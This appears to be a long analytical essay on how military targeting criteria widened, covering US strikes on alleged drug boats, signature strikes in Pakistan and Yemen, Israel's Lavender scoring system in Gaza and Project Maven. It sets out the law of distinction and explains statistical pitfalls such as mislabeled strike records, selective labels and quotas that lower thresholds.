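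If the military also applies Donovan's test of what the boat is doing, a distant connection alone would not be enough for a strike. But if nearly every man in a port counts as an affiliate, the affiliation requirement excludes hardly anyone, and the decision depends almost entirely on how observers interpret the boat's movements.

It is less clear whether the criterion widened during the campaign or was this broad from the start. The public learned about affiliates gradually, but the word "affiliates" may have been in Hegseth's order before the first strike. Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat who has read the classified files, dates the order to October 2025, not August. Officials may have loosened the criteria after the first attacks if he means a revised order, but if he means the original, they wrote a broad rule and then applied it.

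Kaine does describe one kind of widening, between the legal opinion and the military's instructions. In an August 2026 letter to Trump, which his office published in *Kaine Presses President on Military Strikes in Caribbean and Pacific*, he wrote that the strikes had gone "far beyond" the people whom the Justice Department's opinion allowed the military to attack. In a later statement, *Kaine Statement on Latest Reporting on U.S. Strikes Targeting Random Fishing Boats*, he attributed this to the Pentagon's order. The first strike came several days before the Justice Department signed its opinion, when the limits were not yet final. Kaine opposes the campaign and nobody outside the government can check his reading, but he has seen documents that most of the campaign's other critics have not.

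### Three criteria, none of them drugs

At the June hearing, Kaine told Rubio that the military used three criteria to choose boats. Kaine said he could not reveal them but could say that evidence of drugs on board was not one of them. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, added that weapons were not a criterion either.

This is hard to reconcile with the administration's legal argument. If a boat is a lawful target because its cargo earns money for an enemy, the central question should be whether that cargo is on board. The three criteria apparently allow an attack without establishing this. They may include good indirect evidence, such as an intercepted call arranging a delivery, but then the military is attacking based on a proxy for the cargo.

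Kaine's disclosure also seems to conflict with the Post's report in December 2025 that the Pentagon judged affiliation partly by the boat's route, intercepted messages and whether drugs were on board. Both accounts could be true if analysts count visible bales as evidence that a crew works for a cartel but don't require them before an attack. In January 2026, Kaine urged his colleagues to ask about the evidence of drugs for each strike and said they would be "very surprised" by the answers, as quoted in Raw Story's *Lawmaker fires back at Marco Rubio over Venezuela attacks*.

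In response to Kaine's August letter, White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said that all the strikes had been against "designated narcoterrorists bringing deadly poison to our shores". The broadcaster KRDO, which carried the CNN report quoting her, reported that officials would not disclose what determines whether the military destroys a boat or the Coast Guard intercepts it.

The first boat attacked shows how observers could overlook evidence that did not fit the pattern of a smuggling boat. Smuggling boats of this type usually have a crew of two or three, since extra people take up space and fuel. Officers watched live video that clearly showed the 11 men on board, and still attacked. William Baumgartner, a retired admiral who had run Coast Guard drug operations in the Caribbean, called the number an obvious red flag. When someone at a classified briefing asked whether some of the dead might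 have been victims of human trafficking, Rear Admiral Brian Bennett replied, "They could be," according to two people who were there.

### What the Coast Guard finds when it searches

The Coast Guard provides the only public error rate for similar decisions. Its acting commandant, Admiral Kevin Lunday, told Paul that about one in five of the suspect vessels it stopped over 13 months in 2024 and 2025 carried no contraband, which is a precision of about 80%. If the same rate applied to the military's 74 disclosed attacks, about 15 would have hit boats with no drugs on board.

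But the real figure could be much higher or lower. The Coast Guard can stop a boat on a fairly weak suspicion, because a mistake delays the crew but doesn't kill them. If the military attacks only when its intelligence is much stronger, it will make fewer mistakes. Some of the empty boats may also have belonged to smugglers who had thrown their cargo overboard or were on their way to collect it.

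Other differences could make the military's errors more common. The Coast Guard was looking for contraband, whereas the military does not require evidence of drugs. Finding cocaine on a boat also does not show that the crew belongs to a listed group, or that everyone on board is crew. Isacson and Walsh report that people familiar with the routes told the journalism organisation El CLIP that boats often carry drugs on the way out and passengers on the way back.

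The Coast Guard can calculate its error rate because it searches the boats and questions the people on them. The Lead Inspector General reported that from April to June 2026 the Coast Guard carried out 25 drug interdictions in the region, seizing nearly 21 tons of cocaine and detaining 45 people. Over the same three months, the military struck at least 19 boats and killed about 56 people. A missile usually destroys the cargo and kills the crew, so the military cannot easily find out how often it was wrong.

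### Survivors the government did not charge

According to Isacson and Walsh, 28 of the 224 people on the boats attacked by mid-July 2026 survived the initial explosion. Rescuers never found 23 of them. Two others clung to the wreckage of the first boat for about 45 minutes before Bradley ordered a second attack, which killed them. The United States rescued the remaining three and released them to other countries. Nobody has charged them with a crime.

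Two of the three, Jonhatan Obando of Colombia and Andrés Fernando Tufiño of Ecuador, survived a strike on 16 October 2025. Ecuadorian officials told the Post that they released Tufiño within hours because the Americans had given them no drugs, phone records, video or other evidence that could justify holding him. US forces handed the third man over to Costa Rica after attacking the boat he was on in March 2026.

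Pentagon officials told Jacobs they could not hold or try survivors because they "could not satisfy the evidentiary burden", according to The Intercept's *Trump Administration Admits It Doesn’t Know Who Exactly It’s Killing*. That does not prove the men were innocent, since a prosecution could also expose informants or surveillance methods. One official told The Intercept that it was not worth revealing these to convict a minor smuggler. But a trial would have been a rare chance to test the military's intelligence against a living suspect. The New York Times reported that officials had instructions to send survivors abroad, to avoid court cases that might force the government to show its evidence.

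### Who was on the boats

The government does not name the dead, so reporters have had to identify them. The Associated Press interviewed people who knew nine of them, from around Güiria, a poor port in the Venezuelan state of Sucre. Most of the men were smuggling for the first or second time, for at least $500 a trip. They included labourers, a fisherman and a motorcycle taxi driver. Two were low-level career criminals, and another was Luis "Che" Martínez, a well-known local crime boss who died in the first strike.

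These findings support the government's claim that the boats were smuggling, but do little to support its claim that terrorist groups ran them. According to Isacson and Walsh, no reporting describes even Martínez, the crime boss, as a member of a listed group. Jeremy McDermott of InSight Crime, which studies organised crime, said that local gangs had driven Tren de Aragua out of Sucre. A local official in La Guajira, Colombia, told El CLIP that crews were independent labourers hired for each trip by the shipment's owners. A crew member might count as an affiliate for a few days before returning to fishing.

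The men whom reporters have identified are not a representative sample. The Associated Press concentrated on one part of the Venezuelan coast, while most of the strikes have been in the Pacific. Relatives also have reasons to play down a man's involvement in smuggling, and some have received threats, which may keep others from talking. El CLIP's investigation in May 2026, the most complete so far, at least partly identified 20 people, about a tenth of the dead by then.

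In January 2026, the families of two men from a fishing village in Trinidad sued the US government for damages in a federal court in Boston, saying that it had killed innocent men. Chad Joseph, 26, and Rishi Samaroo, 41, had been working in Venezuela, Samaroo on a dairy farm, and both told their wives that they were coming home by boat. Their relatives believe that they died in a strike on 14 October 2025 that killed six people. The lawsuit, *Burnley v. United States*, relies on the Death on the High Seas Act, which covers wrongful deaths at sea, and the Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners sue over some violations of international law.

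Unlike Kareem, the journalist who could not show that the United States had fired at him in Syria, they can point to Trump's own announcement of this strike. They may still struggle to obtain the intelligence behind the strike because the government keeps it classified.

Alejandro Carranza, a Colombian fisherman, died in the second strike, on a boat whose occupants Trump called "confirmed narcoterrorists from Venezuela". The mother of three of his children said that he had never been involved in drug trafficking. The Times noted that he sometimes piloted boats for other people, so he might have carried drugs with or without knowing it. His family filed a complaint in December 2025 with the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which can investigate but cannot force the United States to pay compensation.

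### Whether software helps to choose the boats

Southern Command has Project Maven's software but will not say whether it uses Maven in the strikes. A spokesperson said its targeting tools were "non-disclosable". In *Why won’t the Pentagon say if it’s using AI*, the newsletter writer theiceman cites a Palantir product sheet that lists Southern Command among Maven's users. A former adviser to the command told Manson that it had used Maven to find a drug boat, which a crew then boarded. Finding small boats in a large area of ocean is the sort of job Maven's computer vision was built for.

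There is some evidence that the military does not use Maven for the strikes. A source familiar with the operations told the newsletter that Special Operations Command was adamant it had not used the system. That denial may not cover later strikes, which the military has said were directed by Southern Command's own commander. In March 2026, a senator asked Donovan to promise not to use AI in decisions to kill. "There were only humans involved," he said of the previous night's targeting process. "The data was helping us make decisions." His answer rules out a machine making the final decision, but software could still have found the boat or organised the data. Southern Command has since set up an Autonomous Warfare Command that uses aerial and surface drones to watch for boats, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Southern Command Completes 68th Lethal Drug Boat Strike*.

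The campaign is therefore not a clean comparison between targeting with and without software. If the military does use Maven, it may find more boats and carry out more strikes, as may have happened in Somalia. But officials chose to count a man three steps removed from a gang member as an affiliate and to allow attacks without evidence of drugs. An analyst could apply those criteria without Maven, using a list of names and a video feed.

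## What the law requires of an observable criterion

Scholars had paid almost no attention to the legality of signature strikes when Heller published his analysis in 2013. He concluded that some clearly complied with the principle of distinction, which requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, while others violated it or required evidence that the United States was unlikely to have. When a draft appeared, Lawfare's *Kevin Jon Heller on the Legality of Signature Strikes* noted that he did not reject the strikes outright. Heller's method can be applied to any observable criterion, such as affiliation with a drug cartel or a software-generated score.

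### Heller's two questions

In a lecture summarised by the UCLA International Institute (2013), Heller explained that a strike must meet two conditions to be lawful. The behaviour, if real, must make a person a lawful target, and the attackers must have enough evidence that this person was engaged in it.

Planning an attack meets the legal test because it is part of the fighting. Schmitt and Widmar (2014), who had both advised American forces as military lawyers, write in *On Target* that people involved in planning and executing attacks are clearly targetable. They also discuss Badruddin Haqqani, the Haqqani network commander who directed operations in Afghanistan by radio from Pakistan. He rarely needed to cross the border, but he planned and commanded attacks persistently enough to have a continuous combat function.

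Planning is harder to prove because a camera can't show it. There was little doubt that Badruddin was a lawful target, but the CIA killed his brother by mistake in 2010.

The United States reportedly used 14 or more signatures. Heller sorted several of them in his lecture.

| Reported signature | Heller's verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Transporting weapons | Lawful, though merely being armed is not enough |
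| A known al-Qaeda compound | Lawful, but a mainly civilian compound only while it has a military use |
| "Facilitating" terrorist activity | Depends on what the person does |
| Military-age males in an area of known terrorist activity | Never lawful |
| Associating with known militants | Never lawful |
| Armed men in trucks in territory al-Qaeda controls | Never lawful |

The signature "facilitating" can cover both lawful and unlawful targets. Heller accepted attacks on people who guide an armed group, gather military intelligence in enemy territory or supply ammunition during the fighting, but ruled out attacks on people who recruit, raise money, spread propaganda or provide food and lodging. An analyst who extends the signature from ammunition carriers to people who provide lodging crosses a legal boundary, even though the signature's name stays the same.

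### Why age, company and rifles are not enough

Being a military-age male is not conduct, nor is it a status that permits attack under the law of war. Even if an attacker knew for certain that a man was 25 and lived near militants, the attacker would not know whether he fights. Heller called the military-age male signature an unfortunate remnant of the Vietnam War. In Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes* (2012), he had earlier juxtaposed the Obama administration's reported method of counting dead men with words of William Calley, the lieutenant whose orders led to the My Lai massacre.

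Association with militants fails as a criterion for a similar reason. A militant's associates include his relatives, his grocer and the elders who need his approval to settle a dispute over a mine. Under Article 50(3) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty containing most of the modern rules on targeting, a civilian population keeps its civilian character even when fighters are among it. *Chesney on Attacking Mourners and Rescuers with Drones (Updated)* (Opinio Juris, 2012) cites this rule in reply to an argument about attacks on funerals and rescuers. An attacker may target a fighter at a funeral, but must consider the other mourners under the proportionality rule, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

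Nearly all men in Yemen carry weapons, so riding armed through militant territory is weaker evidence than it looks. Schmitt and Widmar agree that the presence of a group of men with AK-47s in a hostile area is not necessarily enough evidence, because prudent people there arm themselves in self-defence. They think it could be enough if the men carry rocket-propelled grenades, heavy machine guns and explosives in a place that militants often use for ambushes.

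The probability that an armed man is a fighter depends on both the weapon and the place. Suppose that all fighters and half of other men carry rifles, while one fighter in ten and one other man in a thousand carry grenade launchers. The table gives the probabilities based on these invented figures.

| What he carries | Ordinary road, where 1% of men are fighters | Ambush site, where 20% are |
| --- | --- | --- |
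| Rifle | 2% | 33% |
| Grenade launcher | 50% | 96% |

Seeing a man with a rifle only doubles the odds that he is a fighter, while seeing him with a launcher multiplies them by 100. Even so, a man with a launcher on an ordinary road has only an even chance of being a fighter, and he might instead be a guard or an arms dealer.

Heller doubted that the United States usually had the evidence it needed. Confirming that a man belongs to an armed group requires tracking him over time with intercepted communications and human sources. Signature strikes mostly killed low- and middle-level militants, who were unlikely to be tracked that closely. The most controversial strikes also took place where such sources were scarce.

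### Doubt and the duty to check

Under Article 50(1) of the protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but Schmitt and Widmar write that both regard nearly all its targeting rules as customary law, which binds every state.

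Schmitt and Widmar illustrate the doubt rule with civilians sitting on a hillside above a helicopter landing zone in Kunar. Some used radios to warn the Taliban that helicopters were coming, and American forces were allowed to attack them while they did so. Without intelligence that someone was doing this, soldiers had to treat that person as a civilian. In 2011 the NATO commander in Afghanistan, John Allen, ordered his forces to presume that every Afghan was a civilian "until otherwise apparent". In Schmitt and Widmar's view, he was only restating the law.

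The duty to check covers only what is "feasible", which lawyers usually take to mean practicable. Wolf argues that a check is feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs the military burden, such as delay, extra staff or escaped targets. This makes the duty unusually flexible, because a state can cite such burdens to justify skipping a check, though they wouldn't excuse a deliberate attack on civilians.

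Wolf also gives an example of why the duty must cover every stage of targeting. An air force might establish carefully that a factory is a military objective, then order its pilots to fly too high to tell it from similar civilian factories. Careless identification would make the earlier work useless. An army makes the same kind of mistake if it scores a man carefully but then tracks his phone to his brother.

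Doubt can also be a reason to gather more evidence. According to *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL*, scholars have written much more about how certain an attacker must be than about how to become more certain. If an image is blurry, for example, an officer can ask for electronic signals intercepted from the same coordinates and compare them with signals from military radars.

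An army's own rules can show which checks it considers practicable. In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the international lawyers Woodcock and Dorsey discuss the missile strike on the school in Minab. They cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who alleged that internal rules required staff to recheck fully developed targets every three to five years, and that leaders accepted a much slower pace. If the allegation is true, the Pentagon would struggle to argue that rechecking the school was not feasible.

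### How certain is certain enough?

Heller found no international standard for how certain an attacker must be. The treaty gives no percentage, and the choice of one has large consequences. If everyone an army attacked had exactly a 90% chance of being a fighter, it would wrongly target one civilian for every nine fighters on average. At 99%, it would be one for every 99, and at 51%, almost one for every fighter.

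Schmitt and Widmar argue that doubt forbids an attack only if it would make a reasonable attacker in the same or similar circumstances question the person's status. They reject a rule that any doubt forbids an attack, because some doubt is always present in combat. Their standard can be less strict for a soldier under fire than for an officer who has weeks to plan, but it doesn't specify how much doubt is too much for either.

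Woodcock and Dorsey warn that if armies routinely select targets at high speed, their practice may change what counts as reasonable. They report that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, spending 20 minutes checking each target would require about 333 analysts working at any given time. An army with 50 analysts might say that 20 minutes per target was not feasible, although it had created the shortage by producing so many targets.

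Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) rejects that defence, arguing that an army that deliberately shortens the time for checking cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. This seems right for attacks that could wait. It is less convincing when delay would let the enemy attack, since the enemy is then partly responsible for the lack of time.

### What a score stands for

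A score raises Heller's legal question again, because someone has to establish what the score measures. Wolf points out that even a uniform is a proxy, since what makes a soldier a lawful target is his membership in an army, not his clothes. The law therefore can't forbid proxies altogether, but it does require a strong enough link between the proxy and the fact that makes someone a lawful target.

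Several weak proxies can together be strong evidence of membership in a group. In Wolf's invented example, a person who shows all ten signs of membership has a 90% chance of belonging to the group, and one who shows nine might have an 80% chance. A further fact can also lower the probability. If the group has almost no women, learning that the person with all ten signs is female might reduce the chance from 90% to 0.1%.

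A targeting score has to predict something that makes a person a lawful target. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Taylor Kate Woodcock describes Lavender's score as the probability of "membership in or closeness to militant groups", but closeness to a militant group is not a legal ground for attack.

Lawyers disagree about which members of an organised armed group may be attacked. Melzer's guidance requires a continuous combat function, but Schmitt and Widmar would allow attacks on every member, whatever his role. Otherwise, they argue, the law would protect members of such groups better than regular soldiers, whom an enemy can attack even if they never fight. On their view, a score that actually measured membership of Hamas's military wing would measure a lawful basis for attack.

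Even under that view, only members of Hamas's military wing are targetable by membership. Other members are targetable only while they participate directly in the fighting, and civil defence workers have special legal protection. Israeli officers said that Lavender marked police officers and civil defence workers. If the army attacked them because of their jobs alone, it would have failed the legal test under either view of membership.

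Emelie Andersin, a legal researcher at Leiden University, similarly argues in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that widening the definition of an operative undermines the principle of distinction. Signs such as a nickname or a device that a militant once used can also point to a civilian by coincidence. Facial recognition doesn't solve this problem, because a correct match identifies a person without establishing whether he is a lawful target.

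### Can an accepted error rate be lawful?

According to the officers, the Israeli army accepted that about 10% of the people Lavender marked were mistakes. That alone doesn't prove the army broke the law. People make mistakes too, and an army that never measures its analysts' errors may not know how many they make. Wolf treats measuring the error rate as the first precaution an army should take. If the rate is extremely high and reviewers don't correct the errors, using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack. At lower rates, the law may still require further checks if they are feasible.

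A list's average precision does not settle whether a particular attack is lawful. Suppose half the people on a list have a 99% chance of being militants and the other half have an 81% chance. The list's precision is 90%, but a commander who had to be at least 90% sure of each target could attack only the people in the first half. The duty to verify concerns the person he is about to attack, so he needs to know how likely someone with that person's score is to be a militant.

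A known error rate can also strengthen the case for another check. Suppose that an hour's review of each of Lavender's 37,000 names would catch half of the 3,700 mistakes. The review would take 37,000 hours and remove 1,850 people from the list, or one every 20 hours, not counting relatives who might have died with them. If only 1% of the names were wrong, the same review would take 200 hours for each person removed. An army might reasonably consider 200 hours too long to spend to avoid attacking the wrong person, but it would be much harder to argue that 20 hours was too long.

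Several lawyers have concluded that the reported use of Lavender was unlawful. Writing for the Lieber Institute, Andersin argues that a 20-second check of a target's sex could never satisfy the principle of distinction, and that it was unlawful to keep using a flawed system without safeguards if civilian deaths were foreseeable. However, *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) finds that facial recognition can help armies comply with the law in suitable conditions, and recommends that commanders learn how such systems work and take enough time to verify their output.

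Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak conclude more broadly, in their June 2026 paper *Automating Civilian Harm*, that using such software leads to systematic violations of the law of war. On this account, civilian harm is a predictable result of the method, because some civilians will always resemble militants closely enough to score above the threshold. They discuss the paper in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*.

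That argument is strong if the score in effect decides who is attacked, but weaker if it only determines whose file an analyst opens. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots contrasts the doubt rule with the ranking of Gaza's population as potential targets. But an army could score everyone and still presume that each person was a civilian until an analyst found better evidence.

The Israeli military says it works this way. An article in the legal magazine *JUSTICE* defends the military's procedures, describing reviews in which legal advisers check both the facts and the lawfulness of an attack. If analysts independently examined the evidence on each man, the 10% would be the error rate of the leads, not of the attacks. The legal verdict therefore depends largely on whether the officers' or the military's account is accurate.

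Even if an attack was unlawful, a court might not be able to convict anyone for it. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, argue that systems such as Lavender are creating a dangerous gap in accountability. Some lawyers want strict liability, which would not require proof of fault. Scharf and Bazzy would instead have judges adapt the existing rules on accessories and command responsibility. Under command responsibility, a commander can be guilty if he knew or should have known of his subordinates' crimes and failed to act. If an army measured its system's error rate, the result could help prove what its commanders knew, but that could also give them a reason not to measure it.

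### The case for targeting behaviour

Schmitt and Widmar regard much behaviour-based targeting as an ordinary part of war, such as attacking a man who is burying a bomb or driving fighters to an ambush. They describe the law as a careful balance between military necessity and humanity, and warn that states may stop supporting it if critics read it too strictly.

Schmitt and Widmar would also allow an earlier attack, on someone who is building a bomb for imminent use. Melzer's guidance usually protects bomb-makers, on the grounds that they are too far removed from the explosion. Allowing the earlier attack is practical because soldiers may find the workshop but never see anyone plant the bomb. However, it requires harder inferences, since wires and fertiliser also have innocent uses.

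According to a passage quoted by Lawfare, an American official said in 2011 that signature strikes had killed twice as many "wanted terrorists" as personality strikes. If that is true, behaviour did lead the CIA to men it was looking for. But the comparison doesn't include how many other people died in those strikes, so it can't establish how accurate the signatures were.

This defence works best when the attacker can observe the conduct that makes someone targetable. If soldiers hear a man on a hillside reporting helicopters by radio, they know he is taking part in the fighting. Frequently changing phones is not taking part, and even a long list of such habits can show at most that a man probably belongs to a group whose members fight. Under Schmitt and Widmar's broad view of membership, that inference would be legally sufficient if it were reliable enough. They disagree with Heller mainly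 about who counts as a member and how much doubt an attacker may accept, and less about signature strikes themselves. Neither side would accept an attack on someone merely because he was a man with a rifle in a dangerous area.

### Outside armed conflict

These rules apply only in armed conflict. Elsewhere, human rights law and domestic law govern killing by the state. Heller stressed in his lecture at the UCLA International Institute that a strike abroad needs two separate justifications, one for violating another country's territory and one for killing a person. A government that acts in self-defence under the UN Charter may be justified in violating the territory, but it must still justify the killing.

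Human rights law forbids the state to take life arbitrarily. In general, its agents may kill only when they have to stop an imminent threat to life and nothing less will work, so membership of an armed group is not enough. During an armed conflict, an attacker may kill a fighter in his sleep, but a police officer who finds the same man asleep has to arrest him. Heller therefore concluded that human rights law would prohibit most of the signature strikes that the law of war permits. Even a classifier that identified members perfectly would not help, because membership does not establish that a person poses an imminent threat.

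Governments therefore have a strong reason to describe their operations as part of an armed conflict. The United States maintained that the law of war governed all its signature strikes, but Heller disputed this. *Article 51 Self-Defence Against Individuals* argues that states have combined several legal doctrines to widen what counts as an armed conflict and so escape the ban on arbitrary killing. In *The Long-Term International Law Implications of Targeted Killing Practices*, Heyns and Knuckey (2013) ask how such killings abroad, without accountability, will affect the international legal system. Heyns was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions.

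The legal test for the boat strikes depends on whether the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels. If it is not, as many experts maintain, American forces could kill a man only to stop an imminent threat to life, however sure an officer is that he is an affiliate. A cargo of cocaine days from shore would not normally be such a threat. If the administration is right that there is a conflict, the men on board must still be fighters or direct participants in hostilities to be lawful targets, and an affiliate three steps removed from a gang member may be neither.

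## How the criteria widened, and what automation added

The legal test is how closely an observable sign is tied to the fact that makes someone a lawful target. In the cases so far, armed forces loosened that tie by accepting different features, lowering the threshold, recording wrong labels or weakening the check before an attack. They often did several of these at once.

| Case | What changed | Who changed it | Software's part |
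| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pakistan and Yemen, from 2008 | Features (behaviour in place of names), threshold ("reasonable man"), labels (dead men presumed combatants) | Bush, Obama and the CIA | Traced links between people |
| Afghanistan, 2009–2013 | Features (a phone in place of a person), labels ("enemy killed in action"), check (male companions left out of civilian estimates) | NATO and US special operations staff | Tracked phones |
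| SKYNET, 2012 | Labels (phone numbers from reports containing "courier") | NSA analysts | Scored 55 million phone identifiers; no known strikes |
| Somalia, from 2017 | Threshold (near certainty dropped), check (lower ranks could approve) | The Trump administration | Maven detected objects in drone video |
| Kabul, 2021 | Features (ordinary errands taken as signs of a bomb) | The strike cell | No classifier reported |
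| Gaza, from 2023 | Features (a high score), threshold, labels (civil defence workers as operatives), check (a man's voice) | Army leaders and intelligence officers | Lavender scored almost everyone |
| Minab, 2026 | Labels (a school listed as a military site), check (alerts bypassed) | Intelligence staff and commanders | Maven ranked targets in the campaign; its part in this strike is unknown |
| Boat strikes, from 2025 | Features (affiliation, with no evidence of drugs required), threshold ("reasonable certainty") | Hegseth | None established |

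Each kind of change happened at least once without a trained classifier, so automation isn't necessary for drift. The table can't show whether automation makes drift more likely. Most of these cases became public because something had gone wrong, and a force that used software without widening its criteria would attract much less attention.

### Wrong labels that look like success

Suppose, using invented figures, that an armed force kills 100 people, 45 of whom are fighters. It records everyone it kills as an enemy unless it finds evidence that they weren't, and it finds that evidence for five of the other 55. Its records then list 95 enemies and five mistakes, an accuracy of 95%, when the true accuracy is 45%.

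The force's recorded accuracy depends only on how many of the dead the evidence clears. If the force investigated more thoroughly and cleared 30 of 100 dead, its recorded accuracy would fall to 70%, even though it had killed the same people. Commanders whose superiors judge them by such records therefore have a reason not to investigate, and only an independent audit of a sample of the dead would expose the difference between recorded and actual accuracy.

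Suppose engineers use the 95 recorded enemies as training examples, of which 50 (53%) are mislabeled. The classifier would learn whatever the 95 had in common, which might be little more than being men in places the force was watching. Testing it on held-back records wouldn't reveal the problem, because those labels would contain the same errors and the test would count flagging a dead civilian as a success.

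No public document shows that an armed force has retrained a targeting classifier on its own strike records. The doubtful labels reported for SKYNET and Lavender came from earlier decisions about whom to count as a courier or an operative. But the risk is familiar in machine learning. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), a paper on biased data and the EU's AI Act, warns that partly automated labelling is especially likely to reinforce false patterns in training data. Engineers would be using such labelling if they trained Lavender's successor on the names Lavender had listed, treating them as confirmed militants.

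### The people nobody checks

Wrong labels can be corrected, but often a case has no label because an earlier decision kept anyone from seeing the outcome. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. The court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him. Medical researchers have studied a similar problem, called verification bias, since at least 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart diagnosis. Doctors give the definitive test only to some patients, which can make a diagnostic method look better or worse than it is.

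The problem is harder to avoid when the classifier itself selects the cases. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models a decision-maker who sees a person's true outcome only if that person's score reaches the threshold. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 men are fighters, and that a classifier flags 50 men, 40 of them fighters. An army that investigates only those 50 can correctly work out that the classifier's precision is 80%. But the only fighters it knows of are the 40 the classifier flagged, so the classifier seems to have found every fighter when it found 40% of them. The Israeli army's check of Lavender had the same limit, because staff sampled only people the system had already selected.

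In targeting, even a high score often can't be checked against an outcome, because an army that kills a man for his score never sees what he would have done. A bank that lends money, by contrast, learns whether the borrower repays it.

The Israeli military can still count the dead, but it rarely tried to count the civilians among them, even when reviewing strikes, according to 11 officers involved in choosing targets. The officers spoke to The New York Times for its investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024). With so few counts of civilian deaths, officers could hardly check a second proxy, which they used to estimate how many civilians were in a building. The army had divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with its level before the war. Officers then typically assumed that a building's residents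 had fled at the same rate as everyone else in the sector.

On 16 November 2023 the army bombed a house in a largely empty part of Gaza City while trying to destroy a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war. If phone use in the sector had fallen by a hypothetical 80%, the model would have estimated that three people remained. But dozens of relatives had moved in, and 52 people were inside. Two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead. That month, American special operations officers began warning that the model's estimates were badly inaccurate.

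When some labels are missing, the records alone can support at most a range of estimates. If a force identifies 30 of the 100 people it killed, and finds that 20 were fighters and ten were civilians, its precision could be anywhere from 20% to 90%. A force that presumes the unidentified dead were enemies is assuming the top of that range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies what researchers can still infer about an algorithm's accuracy and fairness from such incomplete records.

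Missing labels also make it hard to choose between classifiers. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) examined predictions of neurological recovery after cardiac arrest, where some patients' true outcomes can't be known. Models that performed about equally well on the known cases could make drastically different predictions for the unknown ones. Two versions of a targeting classifier might likewise do equally well on confirmed fighters but select quite different people from the rest of the population.

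### Finding more where the cameras already are

Surveillance can appear to confirm the suspicion that prompted it. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes this feedback loop in PredPol, software that used crime records to predict where police should go. More officers in a district observe more crime there, even if the crime rate hasn't changed, and the new records then attract more officers. Predicting earthquakes from past ones doesn't have this problem, because seismographs are everywhere.

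The same could happen to an army looking for militants. Suppose 100 are hiding in each of two districts, and the army puts 80% of its drones over the northern one. It finds 40 militants in the north and ten in the south. If it divides next year's drones in proportion to those finds, the north will get 80% again, and the army will never learn that both districts have the same number of militants. If it gives the north an even larger share, the error will grow.

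In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which modelled Baltimore, predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than simpler hotspot policing, but its bias grew faster in most scenarios. An early evaluation could therefore approve a system whose fairness advantage later shrinks. Black neighbourhoods received more police on average in most of the simulations, but the direction of the bias depended on the type of crime and the algorithm.

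An attack can also make a false label true. Haji Matin, the Afghan timber trader, became an insurgent leader after US forces, acting on a rival's lie, bombed his house. Matt Trevithick, a researcher who made more than a dozen trips to remote parts of Kunar, told The Intercept that when everyone looks like the enemy, soldiers start shooting and "people actually do become the enemy." Checking the original tip against Matin's later record would have seemed to confirm it.

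### When a quota sets the threshold

Israel began the war in Gaza with a bank of targets that officers had researched in advance. Kingsley reports that the air force went through much of it within days and that intelligence officers came under intense pressure to find more. Five officers said many of them were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day.

Normally, someone chooses a threshold and accepts however many names score above it. With a quota, the number of names is fixed, so the threshold has to fall as the high-scoring names run out. Suppose 300 people score above 90 and another 400 score between 80 and 90. An army that needs 100 new names a day will run out of the first group after three days and the second after a week. By the eighth day it will be attacking people who score in the seventies, even though no one decided that a score in the seventies is good enough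 evidence.

RUSI argues that human involvement may matter most in setting the threshold. An officer with a quota to fill no longer really sets it, even if he approves every name himself.

Limits can also turn into quotas. On 8 October 2023, an Israeli order allowed strikes in Gaza to endanger a total of up to 500 civilians a day. Officials described the limit as a precaution, but Michael Schmitt, who co-wrote *On Target*, told the Times that mid-ranking officers might take it as a number they had to reach. The military removed the limit two days later, which allowed officers to approve as many strikes as they believed were legal.

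### The case that policy was the cause

In Gaza, the Israeli army loosened its targeting rules about two weeks before it approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists. At 1 p.m. on 7 October, while Israeli forces were still fighting Hamas inside Israel, the high command let mid-ranking officers attack the lowest-ranking fighters and risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike. According to Kingsley, the army's definition of a military target also included lookouts and money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds.

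The money changers fit a pattern in which people extended the targeting criterion from those who fight to those who bring in money. NATO added drug traffickers to its list because they financed the Taliban, an American task force defended bombing a cotton gin on the grounds that cotton earned money for ISIS, and the Trump administration justifies sinking boats by what their cargo earns for cartels. None of these extensions required a classifier. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* describes a broader trend in which more and more people and objects become permissible targets. It cites AI targeting in Iran as an example, but the extensions to drug traffickers and cotton came years earlier.

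The pace of attacks has followed policy too. Drone strikes in Afghanistan rose by 72% from 2011 to 2012, as the White House moved towards hunting individuals. In Gaza, the military tightened its rules in November 2023 and again by late January. Its use of munitions fell from a high of nearly 15,000 a month to fewer than 2,500 from February to May. The army presumably still had its software, so it alone did not determine the rate of bombing. The tighter rules don't fully explain the drop either, because the army was also trying to save ammunition.

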